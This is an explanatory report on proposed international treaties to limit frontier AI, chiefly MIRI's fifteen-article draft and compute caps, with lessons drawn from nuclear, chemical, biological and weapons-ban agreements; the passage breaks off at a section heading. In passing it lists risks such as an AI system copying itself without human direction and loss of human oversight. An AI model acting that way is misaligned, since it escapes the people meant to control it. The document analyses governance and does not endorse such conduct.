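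Stelling and colleagues point out that legislators increasingly rely on company frameworks to hold developers to account, but a court can do little to enforce a promise that is too vague to break. Companies can also weaken their promises. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

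## What treaties on frontier AI have been proposed?

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit frontier AI by treaty because companies can rewrite their own promises. They have written at least two full drafts since 2023 and issued several public calls for an agreement. No government is known to have adopted any of these drafts as its negotiating position.

### What each proposal would restrict

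The widest proposals would stop all work towards superintelligence, as researchers use the term. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a similar ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) but offers no treaty text. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on a "trust but verify" agreement. ControlAI, supported by parliamentarians from several parties, is also asking Canada to negotiate such an agreement.

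Miotti had earlier written a complete draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence by name, but its main provision bans AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign warns of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation and loss of human oversight, according to Fast Company South Africa's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations establishing red lines* (2025). More than 200 people signed at first, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. By July 2026 the campaign listed more than 300 prominent supporters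 and over 90 organisations.

The Ukrainian news site Mezha pointed out that the call contains no specific rules. An encyclopedia article, *Global call for AI red lines*, gives examples of what governments might prohibit, such as using AI to design biological weapons or letting an AI system copy itself without human direction. Leaving the red lines unspecified helped attract signatures, but governments would still have to negotiate nearly everything. In early December 2026 there was no sign that they would meet the deadline.

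A more recent proposal is to slow down AI research done by AI systems, because it could advance faster than people can check it. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised this concern in July 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, that AI's self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

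The Associated Press reported that Amodei and Altman also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council can impose obligations on all UN members without a treaty, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The briefing may help build support for limits, but both governments would still have to agree to them.

| Proposal | What it would mainly restrict | Form |
|---|---|---|
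| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | All work towards superintelligence | Full treaty draft |
| Miotti, 2023 | Training above a compute cap | Full treaty draft |
| Miotti, 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Call for a treaty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Dangerous uses and behaviours, still unspecified | Call for an agreement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Pace of automated AI research | Open letter |
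| Amodei, September 2026 | Pace of frontier development | Essay |

Red lines address what people fear more directly than compute caps do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore chose to limit computing power, although they would prefer to limit capabilities.

### The fifteen articles of the MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers published their draft, with notes on each article, in November 2025. They describe its numbers as best guesses. The table also draws on MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft.

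| Article | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Purpose | Parties do not build superintelligence and prevent others in their territory from doing so |
| II | Definitions | Thresholds for training and chip clusters |
| III | Institutions | An Executive Council and a technical body |
| IV | Training | A ban on large training runs; medium ones need approval |
| V | Existing chips | Parties move all but small clusters into declared sites within 120 days |
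| VI | New chips | Inspectors follow chips from factory to data centre |
| VII | Use of chips | Owners switch chips off if inspectors cannot tell what they are doing |
| VIII | Research | Limits on work that makes general AI stronger or cheaper to train |
| IX | Researchers | National agencies enforce the research limits |
| X | Information | Shared intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections |
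| XI | Disputes | Five days to answer another party's concern |
| XII | Protective actions | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action |
| XIII | Model tests | The technical body tests new models to see whether the thresholds still work |
| XIV | Revision | The Council makes amendments; review conference every three years |
| XV | Withdrawal | Unlimited duration; twelve months' notice to leave |

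Article II defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test a model against that definition, so the draft relies on its numerical limits. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement could use at most 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

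These limits are well below current practice. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer could not legally train it again. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep running these, partly because many developers had released the model files and nobody could recall them.

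The limit on chip clusters makes it hard to exceed the training cap in secret. It applies to clusters with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

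Owners of large data centres could keep their chips in place under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### Limits on research

Article VIII would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across many scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each area as "controlled" or "banned", and would monitor work in the controlled areas. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. They could continue work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if it did not improve general AI.

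That boundary would be hard to draw. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model of proteins may also have found a cheaper way to train chatbots. The draft asks governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but the chemist might not recognise the discovery until after publishing it.

The paper argues that enforcement is feasible because few people do this work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, watch where former AI researchers go to work, and place auditors in some organisations. Far more people, probably millions or tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI, so the smaller estimates are useful only while progress depends on a small elite with access to large clusters.

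American law could also be an obstacle. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy rules violate freedom of speech. A ban on publishing a training method would raise the same question, and AI research has many more peaceful uses than research on hydrogen bombs.

### A coalition led by two rivals

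The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and could admit others. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same training thresholds but a different structure. It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council would have made most decisions by majority vote.

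The newer arrangement gives the United States and China more reason to join, since nobody could outvote them. But under the draft, the Council must also agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The earlier version avoided this problem by letting a simple majority approve such a visit.

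Scher and colleagues propose that both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns, which partly makes up for the weakness. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would still have its own evidence, but it would have to choose between tolerating the suspected violation and acting alone.

### Article XII: sanctions and force

A party may take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that a government, company or other group is working on superintelligence, or is about to begin, in violation of the agreement. The target may be inside or outside the coalition. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the work through a cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware.

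Under the draft, such attacks must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical", may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and must publish a statement explaining what it targeted and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to treat an attack that meets these conditions as aggression. The Council reviews every action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

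The low training limits make this article more dangerous. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about half of what the 2025 model DeepSeek-R1 took, would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The requirement of proportionality should rule out bombing a data centre over such a run, but the attacking government would judge that for itself, and its decision would be reviewed only after the attack.

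The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is about to happen, but the harm expected from a model might be years away. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined. Members could accept limits on their own right to object, but the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

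The paper defends the article by arguing that states will act against a threat of this size whatever a treaty contains, and that explicit rules would make deterrence clearer and abuse harder. Its examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The air strikes also show how hard it is to keep force limited, because a much larger war against Iran began eight months later, although the strikes were not its only cause. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so in practice the threat of force would mostly apply to weaker countries.

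### The 2023 draft and ControlAI's ban

Miotti's 2023 draft also sets a cap of 10²⁴ operations, with regulation starting at 10²¹. It is much shorter than the MIRI draft and leaves most of the details of implementation for later. Parties would report their own large stocks of chips and negotiate in good faith on creating an international agency. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Parties would also set up a hotline, protect whistleblowers and test emergency plans for stopping a training run.

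Some of its terms are stricter than those in MIRI's draft. It forbids the "possession and use" of systems above the cap, for military as well as civilian purposes. Governments that adopted it today would have to switch off dozens of existing models, including openly released ones that nobody can withdraw. MIRI's draft avoids this by limiting new training and further training of existing models.

The 2023 draft also defines an operation too narrowly. It counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most large training runs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could claim that most of its training didn't count. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting operations in whatever number format the developer uses.

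The treaty proposed in 2023 would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state had a large data centre. Supporters could start quickly, but the treaty wouldn't restrain the countries with large data centres unless they joined. It has no clause on the use of force, and parties would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each block a response.

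In his 2026 essay, Miotti proposes that members respond to an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He does not mention military force. He also does not specify how close to superintelligence a company may come before the ban applies. A treaty would have to set that limit, and the MIRI draft is an example of how restrictive it might be.

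### Would a cap on compute hold?

The main technical objection to a fixed cap on training compute is that it permits stronger models over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The "effective" compute of a run is the amount that would be needed to get the same result with the methods available when the cap began. After t years, a run that uses the full cap C has an effective compute of C × gᵗ, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

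| Years after the cap begins | A run of 10²⁴ operations, if efficiency triples each year | The same run, if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, the same cap would permit 27 times as much effective compute at the threefold rate and 216 times as much at the sixfold rate. Even at the threefold rate, the effective compute permitted would be above 10²⁵, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) accepts that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below current practice.

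Both drafts allow the cap to be lowered. Under the 2023 draft, the parties would review it every year in Geneva, but they might fail to agree. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. To offset threefold progress each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² operations in three years. A cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach the original cap and 27 days to reach the lower one.

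Governments would therefore also have to monitor smaller clusters. After three years, the limit would fall by a factor of 27, from 16 H100 chips to about 0.6 of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so by the fourth year the limit could fall to the capacity of a single home computer. At the sixfold rate, this would happen in the third year.

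The proposal would restrict research because better training methods would make the cap less effective. Since some progress might continue anyway, the technical body would test models trained in the middle range and adjust the limits. A single discovery can also bring as much progress as years of smaller improvements. According to an estimate cited in the proposal, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

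The reply is sound, but it makes the whole agreement depend on Article VIII, which is the hardest part to enforce because counting chips is much easier than discovering what a small group of mathematicians has worked out. But the threefold rate comes from years in which companies were spending heavily on research and testing ideas on huge clusters. Progress would almost certainly be slower if publishing the results were illegal and the clusters were supervised. Even if the research ban only reduced the gain to 20 per cent a year, the cap would take about 18 years to lose as much of its effect as it would in three years at the threefold rate.

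A limit on training also does not restrict what existing models do. Developers can get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, and models can help design their successors. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Amodei's claim a year later about AI improving itself suggests this judgement may be out of date. If so, inspectors would also need to check what people use existing models for, which the authors consider much harder than detecting new training.

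### A staged start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all fifteen articles at once. They describe six stages as one possible path, not as a recommendation:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as a first cyberattack on power grids or hospitals. They start to track chips at home and work on methods of verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice of major training runs.
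3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force, and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs, security and the distribution of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence under supervision.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But the two governments have not promised to disclose their systems or give notice of training runs, and they have not publicly made the first-stage promise on cyberattacks. The sixth stage shows that MIRI is proposing a delay rather than a permanent ban.

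The website version instead advised against smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. The staged path is more realistic politically, but efficiency keeps improving during the negotiations. If the first three stages took three years, a cap of 10²⁴ would by then permit much stronger models than intended.

### How long would the limits last?

The MIRI draft has no end date. It says a halt might last for decades, and suggests lifting it only after researchers have built up a record of solving safety problems over several years and agree that their methods work. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

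Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He argues that an AI agreement needs such criteria because governments may change their minds quickly about AI's risks and benefits. He prefers a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. An end date makes joining easier, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race ahead as soon as the limits expired. A council of experts could judge the danger instead, though a government that disagreed might leave.

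The proposals also differ on how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. The 2023 draft requires six months, and Finke recommends four. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period could fall behind.

Under the MIRI draft, a country that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Article XII afterwards. These terms make sense if one reckless developer could kill everyone. But the United States or Taiwan would have to give up a major industry to leave, so their right to withdraw would be mostly theoretical. A government might refuse to join for that reason alone.

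### The costs, and who would bear them

Scher and colleagues list five drawbacks of their proposal. It would give up benefits from more capable AI, create openings for authoritarian abuse, cede the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They think the risk of human extinction justifies accepting all five. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the draft again in conference proceedings in July 2026 and still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

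A pause could mean losing medical discoveries as well as economic growth. The paper replies that people could go on using current models and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the researchers who answered the question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Most therefore put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent and that a pause would remove most of it has a strong reason to accept large economic losses. The case is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000, or who doubts that a pause would produce better safety methods.

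The draft would also give governments new powers to track chips, inspect training runs and watch researchers. The proposal argues that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison is convincing only if someone is likely to build one soon and be able to control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything. The proposed safeguards are narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries, but a government that already monitors its scientists would probably not need to change much.

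The American lead is smaller than the objection suggests. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the gap at about seven. Under a joint halt, the United States would keep its existing models and most of the world's AI computing power, and would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead. China might object more strongly, because a freeze would leave it behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

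Some states would refuse to join, but MIRI argues that the agreement could still work if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for now because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that TSMC needs. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. However, MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China despite American export controls. Controls would work better with China's help, though a determined country might still obtain enough chips for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and would need fewer each year.

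The United States and China might themselves refuse to join a treaty. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement among other countries that could start without them. These countries have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory in AI chips. But the United States could offer members trade or security benefits to leave, or threaten to withdraw the benefits they already have. The coalition would last only if its members feared superintelligence more than a dispute with the United States.

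## What do earlier arms-control agreements and agencies show?

Most proposals for limiting AI borrow from older weapons agreements. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites precedents for many of its articles, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1922 naval treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements with meaningful verification since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. Russia left the European treaty in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it.

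### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Under the plan Bernard Baruch presented to the UN, an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could operate less dangerous facilities under licence. Inspectors would search for secret plants, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator.

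The plan relied on ownership because the same plants can supply both power stations and bombs, and an inspector can't see what a government intends to do next year. If the authority alone could run such plants, a government would violate the agreement just by running one.

The two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs, then discuss controls. Soviet leaders also did not want to admit foreign inspectors or lose their veto in a UN where America's allies had a majority. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and nobody carried it out. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested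 in 1949, so he might well have refused better terms too.

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan. He notes that Yoshua Bengio has called the plan "an important avenue to explore" and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also suggested it.

The order of steps might be easier to settle this time. China's best developers are months behind America's, so neither country would have to give up a monopoly. Ownership would be harder to settle, because an authority could take over a mine but not every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. It would also have to buy out or displace some of the world's most valuable companies, whereas in 1946 the American government owned the whole bomb industry.

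### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is less ambitious because it lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. These five countries have promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. The other parties have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Most of them had no such weapons to give up and mainly wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build any. Several, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American protection.

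President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea, which left it. The treaty is only part of the reason the number isn't higher, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments, but it gave them a way to show one another that they were not building nuclear weapons.

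The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise by counting nuclear material. At each plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the month with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 104.5 kg, they must decide whether the missing half kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a benchmark called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. According to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

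The method works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and their own samples. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA.

Counting declared nuclear material doesn't reveal a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some at a site they had visited regularly. States then wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but joining it is voluntary. Inspectors also depend on the host government's cooperation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and on 30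 July it reminded Iran that a check of the declared stock was overdue.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since developers need thousands of them and few factories can make them. But the number of chips needed to train a given model falls as training methods improve, while physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A thief can also copy a model without removing the original, so the theft leaves no shortfall like the one at a declared plant after a government diverts uranium.

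The NPT's unequal treatment of states would be a bigger problem in an AI treaty than it is for nuclear weapons. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, under agreements they offered voluntarily. An AI treaty with the same exemption would exempt the United States and China, where companies train almost all frontier models.

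Other parties increasingly resent the bargain. The treaty's review conference failed in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman blames a deadlock over Iran in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). By the end, negotiators had also deleted a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). In November, in *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), Khotcholava still found disputes over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The inspections continue regardless, because they rest on separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

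### Counting ships and missiles

Rivals of similar strength have also limited their own weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and named the ships to be scrapped. They wanted to avoid a ruinously expensive building race, and battleships are very hard to hide. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

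The START treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellites can photograph silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, which let each side count the other's warheads by counting missiles. Inspectors checked the agreed numbers on a sample of missiles.

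A cap on training compute works the same way, because chips and data centres are easier to count than dangerous abilities. It also shares the naval treaty's weakness, since companies would put more money into whatever the cap did not limit, such as running finished models for longer.

### The chemical convention and what it asks of companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private industry. It entered into force in 1997, has 193 parties, and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had horrified other governments, and the end of the Cold War made Moscow willing to accept inspections. The weapons had also become much less useful against armies with masks and protective suits, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs.

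The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended use, because banning the substances outright would close much of the chemical industry. Chlorine, for example, has killed soldiers and civilians but also purifies water, so the convention allows factories to make it but bans anyone from making it for use as a weapon. It ranks other chemicals by danger in three lists, called schedules, and applies the strictest rules to nerve agents and similar substances with few peaceful uses.

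Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must declare them and may receive inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). "Managed access" rules let a company cover equipment or switch off screens to protect trade secrets, as long as it shows inspectors in some other way that it is complying. American chemical manufacturers helped to develop these rules and supported the convention, partly because it restricts trade with countries that haven't joined.

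Any party may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require a majority of its council to approve such an inspection, so the chemical weapons rule is stronger on paper. No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Challenging a rival is a serious accusation, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

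By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes, never declared everything it had, and according to international investigators its government then used sarin and chlorine against its own people.

Frontier developers already keep the kind of secrets that managed access protects. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, says AI inspectors may need access to code and data centres. But the chemical industry could accept the chemical weapons ban because it made little money from nerve gas, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict AI companies' main product.

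### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, largely because germs act slowly and are hard to control, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992.

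Many governments have wanted inspections for biological weapons since then, but in 2001 the United States rejected a plan that had taken years to negotiate. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that a growing number of experts think real verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon.

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". Russia called the idea brilliant. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a specialist's commentary, found no published plan behind it. At an American event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary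 reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but he did not mention AI when he discussed verification at the end of his speech.

AI could probably help analysts search publications and trade records for signs of a secret programme, but it can't establish what a fermenter in a closed laboratory is for. Fluegel, who sees Trump's speech as a political opening, agrees that AI alone won't be enough.

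By August 2026, American delegates in Geneva were questioning the words "legally-binding" in a draft on future verification of the Biological Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft would only set up another group to discuss the matter. Delegates had agreed on about 93 per cent of the text, at least informally, and had a final week, 7 to 11 December, to finish it. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

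CBW Events also makes the best case for the convention, which is that biological weapons have not become widespread in half a century. The ban may have helped by making them disreputable. It would be risky to expect the same for AI, because many generals want better software, whereas few wanted biological weapons. A large training run is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, which can fit in an ordinary building, but a small team adapting a downloaded model in an office is similarly hard to find.

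### Bans without the great powers

The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munition treaty are the usual models for governments that would move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW. Both ban a class of weapon because it harms civilians, often years after the fighting ends. Neither treaty has an inspectorate. Parties to the landmine treaty report on their own compliance every year, and campaigners, who are often more candid, publish a separate survey.

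Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties have mostly complied. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines and that 157 of the landmine treaty's 162 parties say they have no stockpile. Compliance with the cluster munition treaty has been even better. That treaty has 112 parties, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026), and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any party since 2008.

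The landmine treaty also influenced the United States, which never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that American forces used banned mines only once after the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the country made no new ones. It supplied none to other countries until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. But this restraint was only policy, and on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that lifted the geographic limits on American landmines.

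Russia, Myanmar and others outside the Mine Ban Treaty have kept using mines, and five of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave it. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). The notices took effect six months later. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited the country's defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment". The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025.

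These countries joined when they felt safer. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and all five countries reconsidered after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). A party can't complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so a government that fears an invasion has a reason to leave early. Ukraine was already at war, so it tried to suspend the treaty instead. The other parties rejected this, but Ukraine is making and using the mines anyway.

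The mine-ban treaty has survived the exit of five of its 166 parties, and Lebanon joined it during a conflict. The exits are still a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since most of the five countries border Russia and would expect to face its drones. It is also easier to trace a mine to its maker than to establish who or what chose a drone's target, because investigators can dig up the mine and identify its type.

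### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers by consensus, before armies had used such weapons widely. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The Red Cross had gathered evidence on the injuries for several years, and soldiers found the idea of mass blinding as repellent as civilians did. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban only weeks before the protocol was adopted. A Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale, and governments could see that their own troops would be among the victims.

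The protocol on blinding laser weapons required armies to give up little. They kept lasers that dazzle people temporarily, as well as those that measure distance and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident. The protocol has no inspections, but nobody has found an army blinding people systematically.

This is an encouraging precedent for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would also forbid one use of a technology without banning the rest. But armies want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted the lasers.

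### An IAEA, a CERN or an aviation regulator for AI?

Each of the three agencies that proposals cite does a different job.

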